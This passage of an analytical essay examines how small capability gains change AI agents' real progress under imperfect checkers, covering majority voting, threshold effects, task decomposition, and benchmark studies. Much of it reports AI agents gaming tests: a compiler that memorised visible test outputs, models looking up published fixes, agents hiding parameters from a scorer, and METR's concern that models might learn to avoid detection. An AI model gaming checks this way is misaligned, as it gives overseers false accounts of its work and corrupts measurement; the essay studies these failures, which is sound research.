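In this worst case, voting helps only if accuracy is above 50%. Below that, more votes only make the wrong answer more certain. Just above 50%, one more percentage point of accuracy cuts the cost by three-quarters, while going from 99% to 99.9% cuts it by about a quarter. The method also depends on splitting the task into small steps. If each call had to produce 500 moves and got each one right 99% of the time, fewer than 1% of calls would return a flawless sequence, and two calls would hardly ever agree.

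Voting also requires the calls to make different mistakes. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. But a few moves in the full run were unusually difficult, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Throwing out suspicious answers had only a small effect on average accuracy, but it also reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, which mattered more.

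The result is impressive but narrow. The prompt contained the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Under that strategy, every move had one correct answer, which let MAKER count votes by exact match. A few lines of ordinary code can also solve the puzzle, though Meyerson and colleagues say that producing a solution wasn't the point. They tested execution, which they distinguish from the insight needed to find a plan. They have had promising early results on multiplying large numbers when agents split up the problem themselves, but they leave open whether important real problems can be split this finely.

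During the run, MAKER used agreement between calls as its checker instead of an outside test. This worked well because the model was nearly always right about a single move. But voting fails when most calls make the same mistake. If a hundred calls write a sales program that mishandles refunds and one call gets it right, the correct program will lose the vote.

### Steady improvement that looks sudden

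A large jump in results can also come from the standard for accepting work. Suppose the quality of an agent's attempts follows a bell curve, and a reviewer accepts only attempts above a fixed bar. The first model's average attempt is two standard deviations below the bar, and each new model raises the average by one. The share of attempts accepted goes from 2.3% to 16%, then 50%, then 84%. The second model's acceptance rate is about seven times the first's, even though quality rises by the same amount with each new model.

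*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger models were partly products of all-or-nothing scoring. If an answer counts only when all five of its parts are right, raising the accuracy of each part from 50% to 80% to 95% raises the score from 3% to 33% to 77%. Someone who scored the parts separately would have seen the ability developing earlier.

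The same effect appears on a longer task in the experiment mentioned earlier, in which 12 models tried to reproduce a 2018 study of debate as a way to supervise AI. In the study, two programs, one of them dishonest, argue about which digit is in a picture and take turns revealing pixels to a judge that sees only six in total. To reproduce it, a model had to write code to train the judge and code for the two debaters, which search through possible moves as a chess program does. The researcher who ran the experiment listed 14 requirements for a correct version and gave each model three attempts.

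Under the all-or-nothing standard, nearly every attempt before GPT-5 failed, while all three attempts by GPT-5.6 succeeded. The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, years before attempts began to succeed overall. The last failures were subtle. Some attempts by o3 and GPT-4.1 looked mostly correct but left out a minus sign on the dishonest debater's turns, so the two debaters were cooperating.

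It is a single task with three attempts per model, and the study it reproduces had been public for years. The researcher suggests that models may be improving in a similar way at tasks such as coming up with research ideas, without yet being good enough to succeed. That is possible, but a model that made no progress would also fail, so someone has to measure partial progress to tell the difference. This is difficult because the requirements for a good new idea are much harder to write down than the 14 requirements for a known experiment.

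Whether the jump is real or an illusion depends on why the threshold exists. If a benchmark gives no credit for a program with one wrong sign, the sudden rise in the score exaggerates how much the model changed. But if an engineer has to throw away any sales program that gets refunds wrong, the company gets nothing until the agent meets that requirement, and a lot soon afterwards.

Some work may need only a little help to be accepted. If METR's maintainers rejected a change only for its style, a round of comments could raise the acceptance rate as much as a better model could.

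### Long projects or many small pieces?

The long horizons on ES tasks may reflect the nature of the tasks more than the ability of the agents. In the LessWrong discussion of Greenblatt's Redwood Research post, a commenter proposed measuring a project by the smallest T for which an unlimited supply of people could finish it if each worked on it for only T hours. The commenter thought that for many easily checked projects, T is far shorter than the time one person would need for the whole job.

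Rewriting an existing program is the clearest case of a task that divides well. A newcomer can pick one failing test, run the old program to see what it should do, write the missing piece, and use the tests to check that nothing else broke before the next newcomer takes over. The commenter expected a huge team working this way to make many mistakes in whatever the tests didn't cover, and to write code that is hard to maintain. AI rewrites now fail in roughly this way. Searching for security holes also divides well, since different people can look in different places and follow up the best leads.

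On this measure, the horizon for Greenblatt's projects might be a few days or a week instead of months or a year. The commenter concluded that AIs would perform less impressively on work that is hard to hand to a large team that knows little about the project, even if AI companies could train on such work.

Greenblatt broadly agreed, and said that his own scaffold mostly just splits up tasks. He replied that he had been assuming a budget between 1% and 100% of the cost of human labour, not an unlimited one. He also thought that a short horizon on the new measure could still matter a great deal. An AI that could match a relay of people who each get one week, and who together use up to about 100 times the normal hours, might speed up AI research a lot. He expected AI systems to become unusually good at working in relays, because they can leave notes for each other and quickly absorb a written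 account of a complicated situation.

The commenter accepted the point about budgets and agreed that short horizons could have large effects, and that perhaps even today's could, given broader training and a lot of tedious work. But the effects would be uneven. AI would speed up work that divides easily, learn less on the job, and do well mostly on tasks similar to its training. People would stay closely involved for longer.

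If most projects can be divided into pieces, there is another threshold in the length of piece an AI can do reliably. A commenter on the Redwood Research blog suggests that once this length reaches perhaps eight hours, a coordinating agent could split a project of any length into such pieces, and the horizon would "go vertical" for well-specified tasks. On that view, going from six-hour pieces to eight-hour ones might open up projects that take years. But an agent that could do every part of a project may still not know what the parts are, or may divide the work in a way that looks sensible but leaves parts that don't fit together.

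This objection narrows Greenblatt's claim without refuting it. The progress-per-step model already applies only when the work comes in small changes that a checker can judge one at a time. Speeding up a slow program often meets this condition, but choosing the design of an expensive training run may not, because the effect of one decision depends on the others and only shows up at the end. A small capability gain is much more likely to have a large effect on work that meets the condition than on work that doesn't, even if both have equally good metrics.

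### The slow growth of judgement

Tasks that are hard to check need judgement, or taste, which Greenblatt describes as making reasonable calls in cases that aren't straightforward. In his Redwood Research post, he says he thinks AI's judgement is quite bad in many domains and is improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to work as an agent. This is his impression, and he gives no measurements.

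One explanation he suggests is that taste comes mainly from pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text, or from reinforcement learning in the particular domain. Taste doesn't seem to carry over well between domains. Where companies can't easily use reinforcement learning, it would therefore improve only as fast as pretraining, which he estimates is two to three times slower than AI progress overall. He also thought pretraining might advance especially fast in 2026, which could close the gap sooner.

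His own trials fit this picture. On one AI research task, improving something that people had already optimised well, the agent made as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a bit over a week. It was poor at finding ideas, choosing between them and deciding how long to spend on each, and it mostly made small adjustments. When he tried to automate small safety research projects, the biggest obstacle was that the agents made somewhat bad choices or judged something to be good when it wasn't. He often compensated by making them far more thorough, which added a lot of low-value work.

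That remedy is expensive when each experiment costs a lot. To use costly experiments as efficiently as the best human researchers do, AI would need research taste as good as theirs, which Greenblatt thought was at least several years away at the current rate. But he doesn't think AI needs taste that good to make a large difference. As he understands it, much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, and very fast engineers with mediocre taste would speed it up considerably.

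The progress-per-step model gives some support to both sides. Better judgement leads to better proposals, so even if judgement improves more slowly than other skills, it might raise p from 30% to 32% over a period in which improvement at the faster rate would have raised it to 35%. With the weak checker, that smaller gain still increases progress by about 73%. But slower improvement can add years of delay for an agent that starts well below break-even. If its share of good changes is 15% and rises by five percentage points a year, it will become useful in about two and a half years. At a third of that pace, it will take more than seven.

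A person can supply some of the missing judgement in the meantime. Greenblatt expects large gains from having someone advise an agent for 15 minutes, perhaps once a day, because many of the agent's mistakes are obvious even to a person who barely knows the project, though the agents he used weren't especially good at taking the advice.

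## Whether stronger models game the score more or less

A more capable agent makes more good changes to the sales program, but it may also find more ways to fool the company's test. In the progress-per-step model, raising the share of changes that are improvements from 30% to 35% doesn't speed up the work if the weak checker's false-positive rate also rises from 30% to 40%. The benefit disappears once that rate passes about 38%, and above 43% the agent makes the program worse. So a capability gain can help or hurt, depending on whether the agent's bad changes become easier or harder for the checker to catch.

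### Passing every visible test

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write 30 programs from scratch. The reference versions range from about 1,500 lines of code for a parser for a common data format to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel. The agent gets a written specification and visible tests, each covering a single feature, which it can run as it works. Zhao and colleagues then run held-out tests that combine the same features as a real user would. In a database task, for example, separate visible tests check that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter groups, while a held-out test may need all three in one query. The reference programs pass every test, so every task is possible.

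One study defines the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate. It measured this gap in about 2,000 runs, using OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents and an open-source agent with several other models. In each run, a search program repeatedly prompted the agent to improve on an earlier version of the code.

Every model got close to the maximum on the visible tests, but the held-out scores varied widely. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two scores, though none had a gap of zero. The gap also grew with the length of the reference program. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in length. However, length doesn't predict the gap in a single run well, since the R² was only 0.21.

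Longer search did not reliably close the gap between visible and held-out scores, and sometimes widened it. In one search for a C compiler, an early version was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Another version just stored the expected outputs for the visible tests, and passed 97% of those and 0% of the held-out ones. The search kept the second version because it selected versions by their visible score.

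Zhao and colleagues then added visible tests that combined features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. The researchers suggest that extra tests help when the agent can do the work but hasn't had the right feedback, and may do harm when the work is too hard for it.

### Gaming or poor engineering

Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as gaming, but when they inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. Far more often, features worked separately but not together, or the program failed on unusual inputs. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, and they say the agent was not deliberately gaming the tests. An agent that writes a join and a filter that work only separately has still improved the program's true quality, but by less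 than the visible score suggests.

A compiler that nobody had optimised against SpecBench's compiler tests also had a gap between its visible and held-out scores. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, using a different test suite, and it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. It handled nearly all valid programs correctly but accepted many invalid ones, which its development test suite had never covered. A gap of zero can also be misleading, since some agents got one by writing a compiler that didn't work at all.

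The finding that stronger models have smaller gaps also needs careful interpretation. When every model passes nearly 100% of the visible tests, the gap is roughly 100 minus the held-out score, so a smaller gap mostly means that the model writes better programs. This still supports Greenblatt's claim, because the more capable models did better work while pursuing a visible score that could no longer distinguish between them. But it is only weak evidence of whether they are less inclined to cheat.

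Zhao and colleagues also used a crude measure of capability, MMLU, which is a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects and doesn't measure the ability to build a large program. The models worked in different scaffolds too, which may account for some of the differences. But when the models were divided by their SWE-bench scores instead, the weaker group again produced fewer sound programs and more whose features didn't work together.

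The same team's earlier study, included as an appendix, raises the same problem of interpretation. Agents tried to speed up kernels, and 73.8% of the optimisations made the kernel faster in isolation without speeding up a full training run. Across optimisation runs, the gap between apparent and real success grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Some of this was probably gaming, but even a genuine doubling of a kernel's speed barely shortens training if the kernel takes up only 1% of the training time.

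### Stronger agents in simulated worlds

In some older experiments, true quality fell as capability rose. For *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used reinforcement learning to train agents in simulations of road traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed rewards and compared agents of different sizes, scoring each agent by both the flawed reward and the true one. For five of the nine, true reward fell as the agents got larger, and for four of those five it fell abruptly at a certain size.

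In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. The true aim was to keep journeys short, but the agent was rewarded for the average speed of all the cars. Small agents learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger agents stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make room, but it made the average journey longer because the stopped car never left the ramp.

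In most cases the flawed and true rewards were strongly positively correlated, even in agents that had learned to exploit the difference. A score can therefore look sound with weak agents and fail once an agent is strong enough to find a new strategy. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad agents by comparing their behaviour with a trusted smaller agent's, but each detector did little better than chance, or worse, in at least one setting.

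Greater capability didn't always do harm. In the Atari game, one flawed reward favoured surviving long and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which raised both rewards.

The agents in the traffic simulation learned about commuters only from the reward. A language model can use the specification and what it has learned about software to infer that nobody wants a compiler that memorises its tests. More capable language models should be better at working out what the user wants, but they may still not act on it. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the larger of two language models exploited a flawed reward no more than the smaller one, but neither was capable enough to plan a deception.

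### Three time horizons for one model

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counted exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task didn't allow as cheating. In some runs the model uncovered information about hidden tests or expected answers. The estimated horizon depended on how METR treated these runs.

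| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a user who would throw the result away, but it understates the model's ability if the model could have done the task honestly. Counting it as success treats finding the answer as equal to working it out. Discarding the cheating runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

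Sol cheated more than any of the public models METR had tested, but this doesn't show that it cheated more because it was more capable. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR thought Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing models. METR also believes that the prompt and the exact wording of a task can change how often a model cheats.

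OpenAI saw related behaviour in its own tests. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 1 in 400 coding tasks drawn from OpenAI employees' work, far more often than its predecessor. OpenAI said the model was too eager to finish the task and interpreted instructions too permissively. The same persistence may help make an agent good at long projects, in which case training agents for long projects could easily encourage this behaviour.

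### A rise and fall across model generations

A later audit found that cheating rates rose steeply over several generations of models and then fell. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. Language models judged the record of each run and confirmed a violation only if the record showed a specific trick, evidence that the agent had chosen it knowingly, and a connection to the grade. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs by hand. They agreed on 31, and the automated judges gave the same verdict on all 31.

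The largest changes were on SWE-bench Pro, which consists of real software problems. The comparison uses tasks that all of a company's earlier models had passed, so those models have equal totals by design. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Model | Tasks passed | Tasks with a confirmed violation | Tasks without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 (24%) | 37 |
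| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 (73%) | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 (11%) | 32 |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 (2%) | 102 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 (68%) | 33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 (0%) | 96 |

Sol cheated on 70 tasks where GPT-5.1 hadn't, so it was finding ways to cheat that the older model had missed or not used. Most of the later drop in cheating came from models no longer looking up the published fix in the project's history.

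Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall in cheating to better alignment, because they didn't give every model the same access to the internet or to project history, and the newest models may have had fewer chances to cheat. Either way, Astra passed at least 63 of the 71 tasks on which Sol had cheated, with no confirmed violation, and Fable 5.1 did the same on at least 20 of the 36 on which Fable 5 had cheated. The newer models could therefore do most of these tasks properly, unless they remembered the fixes from training, which the record of a run might not reveal.

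Both companies' newest models passed fewer tasks than the models they replaced, so anyone who looked only at that number would have concluded that they were worse. But if we count only the passes without a confirmed violation, Fable 5.1 did about two and a half times as well as Fable 5, and Astra did almost three times as well as Sol.

The direction can also differ between benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a command line, confirmed violations by OpenAI's models fell from 12.8% of tasks with Sol to zero with Astra. The rate for Anthropic's models rose from 1.5% with Fable 5 to 3% with Fable 5.1, an increase so small that one or two tasks could explain it.

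A low rate of detected cheating is only partly reassuring. METR regarded Sol's overt cheating as a sign that OpenAI could detect such behaviour. It warned that if future models appeared to misbehave much less, they might have learned to avoid detection.

Two studies of Claude Opus 4.8 seem to contradict each other. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports an audit by the coding company Cursor in which 63% of the model's successful SWE-bench Pro solutions came from finding the existing fix. Its scores dropped sharply when Cursor blocked access to such fixes. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested models on 20 different tasks and concluded that recent Claude models no longer had the cheating problem users had reported earlier. Both could be right, because a benchmark built from old, publicly solved bugs gives models a chance to look up the answers that other tasks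 may not.

A company with a real bug might also be happy if the agent found a published fix, because the program would work and its true quality would have gone up. The same act spoils a benchmark, which is supposed to measure whether the model can solve a problem that nobody has solved yet.

### Scores that the agent can't see

Held-out tests can reveal gaming only in the behaviour they cover. SpecBench's held-out tests were informative because they combined features that the visible tests checked separately. In *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), agents could easily cheat on short programming problems, and held-out tests added very little to what a language model judge could detect. But the judge was highly effective only in unambiguous cases.

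Another method is to score the same work twice. The agent works or trains against a scorer that is easy to run but gameable, and the developers use a strict scorer only for auditing. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses this method to study models of 7 to 14 billion parameters trained on programming-contest problems. The training reward depends on the gameable scorer, and the difference between the two pass rates shows how much of the apparent success is false.

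For the sales program, the gameable scorer could be the company's test on one sample file, and the strict scorer could compare the old and new versions on thousands of random records, including refunds. Suppose that over a week the pass rate rises from 60% to 80% on the gameable scorer and from 55% to 70% on the strict one. The gameable score exaggerates the progress but is still useful for tracking it. If the gameable score instead rises to 90% while the strict score falls to 50%, the company should stop and repair the test.

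The strict scorer stays trustworthy only if the company rarely acts on its results. If the company always keeps the version with the best strict score, that score becomes the new target. Even telling the agent which versions failed the audit reveals something about what the audit checks.

A private data split, like the private inputs that Liu and colleagues use, changes the data but not the scoring rule, so it can't fix a bad rule. A rule that doesn't account for tangled code on the public data won't account for it on the private data either.

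Developers can also look for signs that a gain is false. Shetty and Jain (2025) added a second check to GSO, a benchmark for making code faster. When a change passes the tests, GPT-5 compares it with an expert's change and judges it against a written standard for genuine improvement. The majority of several votes decides. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a model whose SWE-bench Pro score jumped by 20% over a weekend of training, to about 64%. The company suspected a loophole because the model's scores on other benchmarks hadn't moved in the same way, and it found one.

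Asking agents to check their own work for gaming is less dependable. In the earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, having the agent review its search for signs of gaming after every apparent improvement reduced the share of kernel optimisations with only apparent gains from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a set of algorithm problems, the same procedure raised the share from 44.1% to 64.8%.

Closing a loophole takes more than blocking the trick someone noticed. Luo and colleagues blocked one route to a protected answer and confirmed that the recorded trick no longer worked. They then let agents try the task again, and one of seven attempts found hidden test material left elsewhere. After they removed that copy, none of four new attempts reached the material, and one solved the task legitimately. This was one of only three repairs they studied in detail.

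### A research agent with private scores

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes agents that search for better solutions to research problems, such as smaller quantum circuits. Each run starts from an earlier solution, called its parent, and lasts up to about an hour. The agent sees only a public score. If a problem has hidden data, a private score determines what counts as a result.

Ganesan classified 104 runs on 14 problems by comparing each run's public score with its parent's.

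| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Better than its parent | 39 |
| Equal to its parent | 58 |
| Worse than its parent | 2 |
| No valid solution | 5 |

Eight of the 39 apparent improvements came wholly or partly from faults in the scorers. If the other 31 are sound, the public score was correct about four times in five when it showed an improvement, and about 30% of all runs made real progress. The score was therefore useful by most standards, even though agents gamed the scorers four times, usually within a single round of the search.

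One task was to build the smallest neural network that could add ten-digit numbers. An agent got the official size down to one parameter by putting four others where the scorer didn't count them. After Ganesan repaired the rule, the network had five parameters, which was still a real improvement on the previous record of ten under the stricter rule.

Ganesan attributes the trustworthy results to the private scores and to careful testing of the scorers on cases with known answers. But when a program could check a solution exactly, the private score came from running the same checker again, so it could not expose a mistake in the checker. Reading the agents' notes also helped, because in two of the four cases the agents had described the exploit before Ganesan found it.

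A different failure, which required no cheating, occurred when an agent wrote the scorer. The scorer gave worse solutions higher scores, and none of the automatic checks caught this. They tested whether the scorer accepted valid solutions and rejected invalid ones, but not whether it ranked better solutions higher.

The study can't show how capability affects gaming, because one model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did all the searching. Ganesan saw no attempts to read the hidden data, but didn't systematically check the records for them.

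### Ability, inclination and the checks

Whether a stronger model games the score more or less depends on its ability to do the task properly, its tendency to cheat, and the quality of the checks. Some experiments change one of these while keeping the others roughly the same.

Instructions can change how inclined a model is to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) planted a weakness in each task that let agents cheat. Telling agents not to exploit such weaknesses reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. Telling them more about the specific weakness reduced cheating further for four of the five models, even though the extra detail could have made it easier.

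Training may also change how inclined a model is to game the score. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time, compared with 13.9% for a sibling model trained with more reinforcement learning. The extra training probably also made the sibling better at solving problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate inclination. *EvalSafetyGap* does not infer any general effect of model size from differences between models.

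The opportunity to cheat depends on the task. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) flagged cheating in most runs on a tool-calling benchmark but found none on a mathematics competition. On tasks where cheating was possible, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 cheated an average of 1.6 times per run, compared with 0.3 and 0.1 times for two GPT models.

The effect of ability is harder to predict. *Coding or Cheating?* found that more models tended to cheat on tasks at the edge of what models can solve, so a model that can solve those tasks easily might have less reason to cheat. But cheating can also take skill. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), small models cheated less often on harder programming problems than on easier ones, which the study attributes to the difficulty of making a cheat work.

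The progress-per-step model can combine the three. Suppose the weak checker still accepts 80% of improvements and 30% of ordinary setbacks, but accepts 90% of setbacks the agent designed to fool it.

| Agent | Share of changes that are improvements | Share of setbacks that are gamed | Progress per 1,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, honest | 30% | 0% | 30 |
| Stronger, honest | 35% | 0% | 85 |
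| Stronger, cheats | 35% | 30% | −32 |
| Much stronger, cheats as often | 45% | 30% | 96 |

The third agent is more capable than the first but ruins the program. The fourth games the same share of its setbacks as the third, but it has fewer setbacks and makes enough real improvements to outweigh them. If the company fixed its checker so that gamed setbacks passed no more often than ordinary ones, the third agent would do as well as the second. Without that fix, the 35% agent loses its advantage over the original once it games about one setback in seven.

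These figures assume that the agent cheats only on changes that would otherwise have been setbacks. But Fable 5 cheated on at least 20 tasks that its successor passed without a confirmed violation, and Fable 5 may have been able to pass some of them without cheating. If an agent cheats when it could have made a real improvement, a smaller share of its changes are improvements, so the damage would be greater than the table shows.

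## Results so far on coding and research tasks

Testing Greenblatt's claim requires a measure of capability separate from the flawed score. One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single number. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had the highest score at 161, and GPT-5.5 Pro had 160, according to the news site ProPakistani.

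A small gain can be roughly defined as 3.5 points, which is three months of progress at this rate. Smaller gains are hard to detect on the index because the 90% intervals for individual models are about 3 to 5 points wide. Studies of coding and research agents rarely report a separate measure of capability alongside their own results, so the comparison is usually rough.

### Rebuilding programs against exact tests

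In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* benchmark, an agent has to rebuild an existing command-line program without seeing its source code. The agent can run the original as often as it likes and see the output. It also gets the documentation and some example tests, but has no internet access. The 25 programs range from small Unix utilities to interpreters and cryptography tools. METR funded the benchmark and helped develop it. Rein (2026) presented the first results in April as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take people weeks.

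Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and the agent never sees about a third of them. To pass a test, the new program must print exactly what the original prints. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the program passes every test, including the hidden ones. An agent can't call the original program, because scoring happens in a separate environment that doesn't contain it. A table of memorised outputs would fail the hidden tests. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

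This is about as complete as a progress metric gets, but it doesn't measure how the code is written, so a rebuilt program that no engineer could maintain would get full marks.

The best-known result is for gotree, a toolkit for analysing evolutionary trees with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Strictly speaking, gotree is still unsolved, because the best versions failed one of the 2,001 tests, which covers an obscure command that edits dates.

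At 40 hours a week, the human estimate is 80 to 680 hours. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on METR's own tasks at a little under five hours, which is 17 to 140 times shorter. Greenblatt's factor of 20 falls within that range, but Opus 4.7 is a newer model, and success on one program doesn't establish a 50% success rate on programs of that length.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives these overall scores from the full release of the benchmark. The first row is Epoch AI's estimate.

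| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Leading models a year earlier | About 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% |

The best score therefore nearly doubled in a year, while the capabilities index rose by about 14 points, but a year of progress is hard to call a small gain in capability. General capability does not easily explain the differences between companies. Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5 by 12 percentage points, although the index puts GPT-5.5 Pro, a stronger version of GPT-5.5, at 160 and Claude Opus 4.8, the successor to Opus 4.7, at 158. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored barely higher than the leaders of a year before.

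Part of the rise probably comes from the all-or-nothing standard. Even when models failed, they typically passed at least 90% of the tests. If a rebuilt program fails 2 of its 2,000 tests on average, and the failures are independent, it will pass all 2,000 about 14% of the time. Reducing the average to one failure raises that to 37%, and reducing it to half a failure raises it to 61%. Over the same range, the average share of tests passed rises only from 99.9% to 99.975%.

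Larger budgets may explain another part of the improvement. In April, Claude Opus 4.6 reached its token limit before it had rebuilt Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. Epoch AI said in its announcement, quoted in Axis of Ordinary's *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026), that the model was still making progress and would plausibly have finished with a higher budget. Opus 4.7 later succeeded, possibly because it was a better model, but possibly also because it had more time. One run on a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

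According to results quoted in *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026), models rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs perfectly at least once, got above 99% on four more, and never reached 99% on the remaining four. They struggled most with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code. The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the largest tasks, which seems to conflict with the success on Pkl. The two accounts may use different standards, since Epoch AI also describes gotree as successfully rebuilt even though no version passed every test.

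The programs are all open source, so the models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for signs of memorisation. Models rebuilt several programs that showed none and failed on some that did show them. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation may contribute to the results but doesn't dominate them.

Epoch AI now also maintains a leaderboard on a harder selection, which drops the small programs and keeps 15 medium and large ones. The agent must write each program in two languages, usually Go and the much rarer Ada. It gets three attempts at each of the 30 tasks, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt. Leaderboard scores are not comparable with the 56% above, and the seven-day limit would have cut off the 19-day run.

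METR has suggested two reasons why agents do better on MirrorCode than on METR's own suite. MirrorCode's tasks come with a precise specification that agents can check their work against, and AI companies may already be training on similar tasks. Only the first reason would support Greenblatt's account, in which agents succeed by checking and repairing their own work. If the second reason is right, the better results would come from a lot of training on this kind of task, and would be weaker evidence of what a general gain in capability would do.

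### A 52-fold speed-up

Anthropic gives its models the task of speeding up code that trains an AI model. It reports that they made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. Running time is easy to measure precisely, but it doesn't show whether the new code is readable or whether the same changes would help in a full-scale training run. It is also easy to game, as METR found on a similar task, so the reliability of these figures depends on how well Anthropic checked for gaming.

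The capabilities index would have risen by about 13 points in those eleven months. The speed-up doubled roughly every 2.7 months, or every three points on the index. Much of what looks like the kind of amplification Greenblatt has in mind comes from measuring the total speed-up instead of counting improvements. Speed-ups multiply, so if every successful change makes the code 10% faster, a 3-fold speed-up takes about 12 changes and a 52-fold speed-up about 41. An agent that finds three and a half times as many improvements therefore gets a speed-up 17 times as large.

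*Accelerate Bench* scores an agent by the share of the running time it removes. The same progress looks modest on this measure, because the first result would score 0.67 and the second 0.98. Which measure matters depends on how the company uses the code. If it runs one job overnight, most of the benefit came with the first threefold speed-up. If it can use the saved time to run 52 experiments instead of one, the later gains matter far more.

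### Code that maintainers would accept

Software companies care about more than correct output. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), maintainers of open-source projects write the grading criteria, which cover correctness, design and thoroughness. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, made this version harder than the last by setting stricter standards and larger tasks, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code on average.

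| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The best and worst of these models are less than 8 points apart on the old version but almost 22 points apart on the new one, where the best scores nearly twice as much as the worst. Models that scored similarly on easier work therefore differed greatly on harder work that takes more judgement to grade, which is roughly what one would expect from Greenblatt's claim.

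The scores on the old version may instead have been close because developers had time to tune their models to it. SWE-2 came third on the old version and last on the new one, which fits tuning better than a small difference in capability. The old score is also not an independent measure of capability, since it comes from the same company and the same kind of task as the new one. And because Cognition changed the grading and the size of the tasks at the same time, nobody can tell from these figures which change separated the models.

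### Research with a quick score and a slow one

A machine-learning researcher can often test an idea on a small scale in minutes, but needs a long training run to find out whether it works. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ten tasks like this, built from existing research projects. An agent gets four hours on one graphics chip to improve a project's training algorithm, and can check a quick score as often as it likes. Chi and colleagues then run the finished code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the result with an evaluator the agent never had access to.

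All ten tasks share one scale, on which 0 is the score of a model that has learned nothing, 0.1 is the score of the project's original algorithm, and 1 is a perfect result. The average across 290 attempts was 0.166. In 124 of them (43%), the agent ended with a worse algorithm than it started with.

The average is low partly because a perfect score is very far off. For one task, it would require a model that predicts every word of a text with certainty, which is impossible. Comparing how much each system improved on the original algorithm is more informative.

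| System | Average score | Gain over the original algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.250 | 0.150 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.191 | 0.091 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.174 | 0.074 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.145 | 0.045 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.135 | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.117 | 0.017 |

Opus 5's score is about twice Luna's, but its gain is nearly nine times as large. This resembles the progress-per-step model, in which a modest improvement can greatly help an agent just above break-even. However, Opus 5 is much more capable than Luna, not just modestly better.

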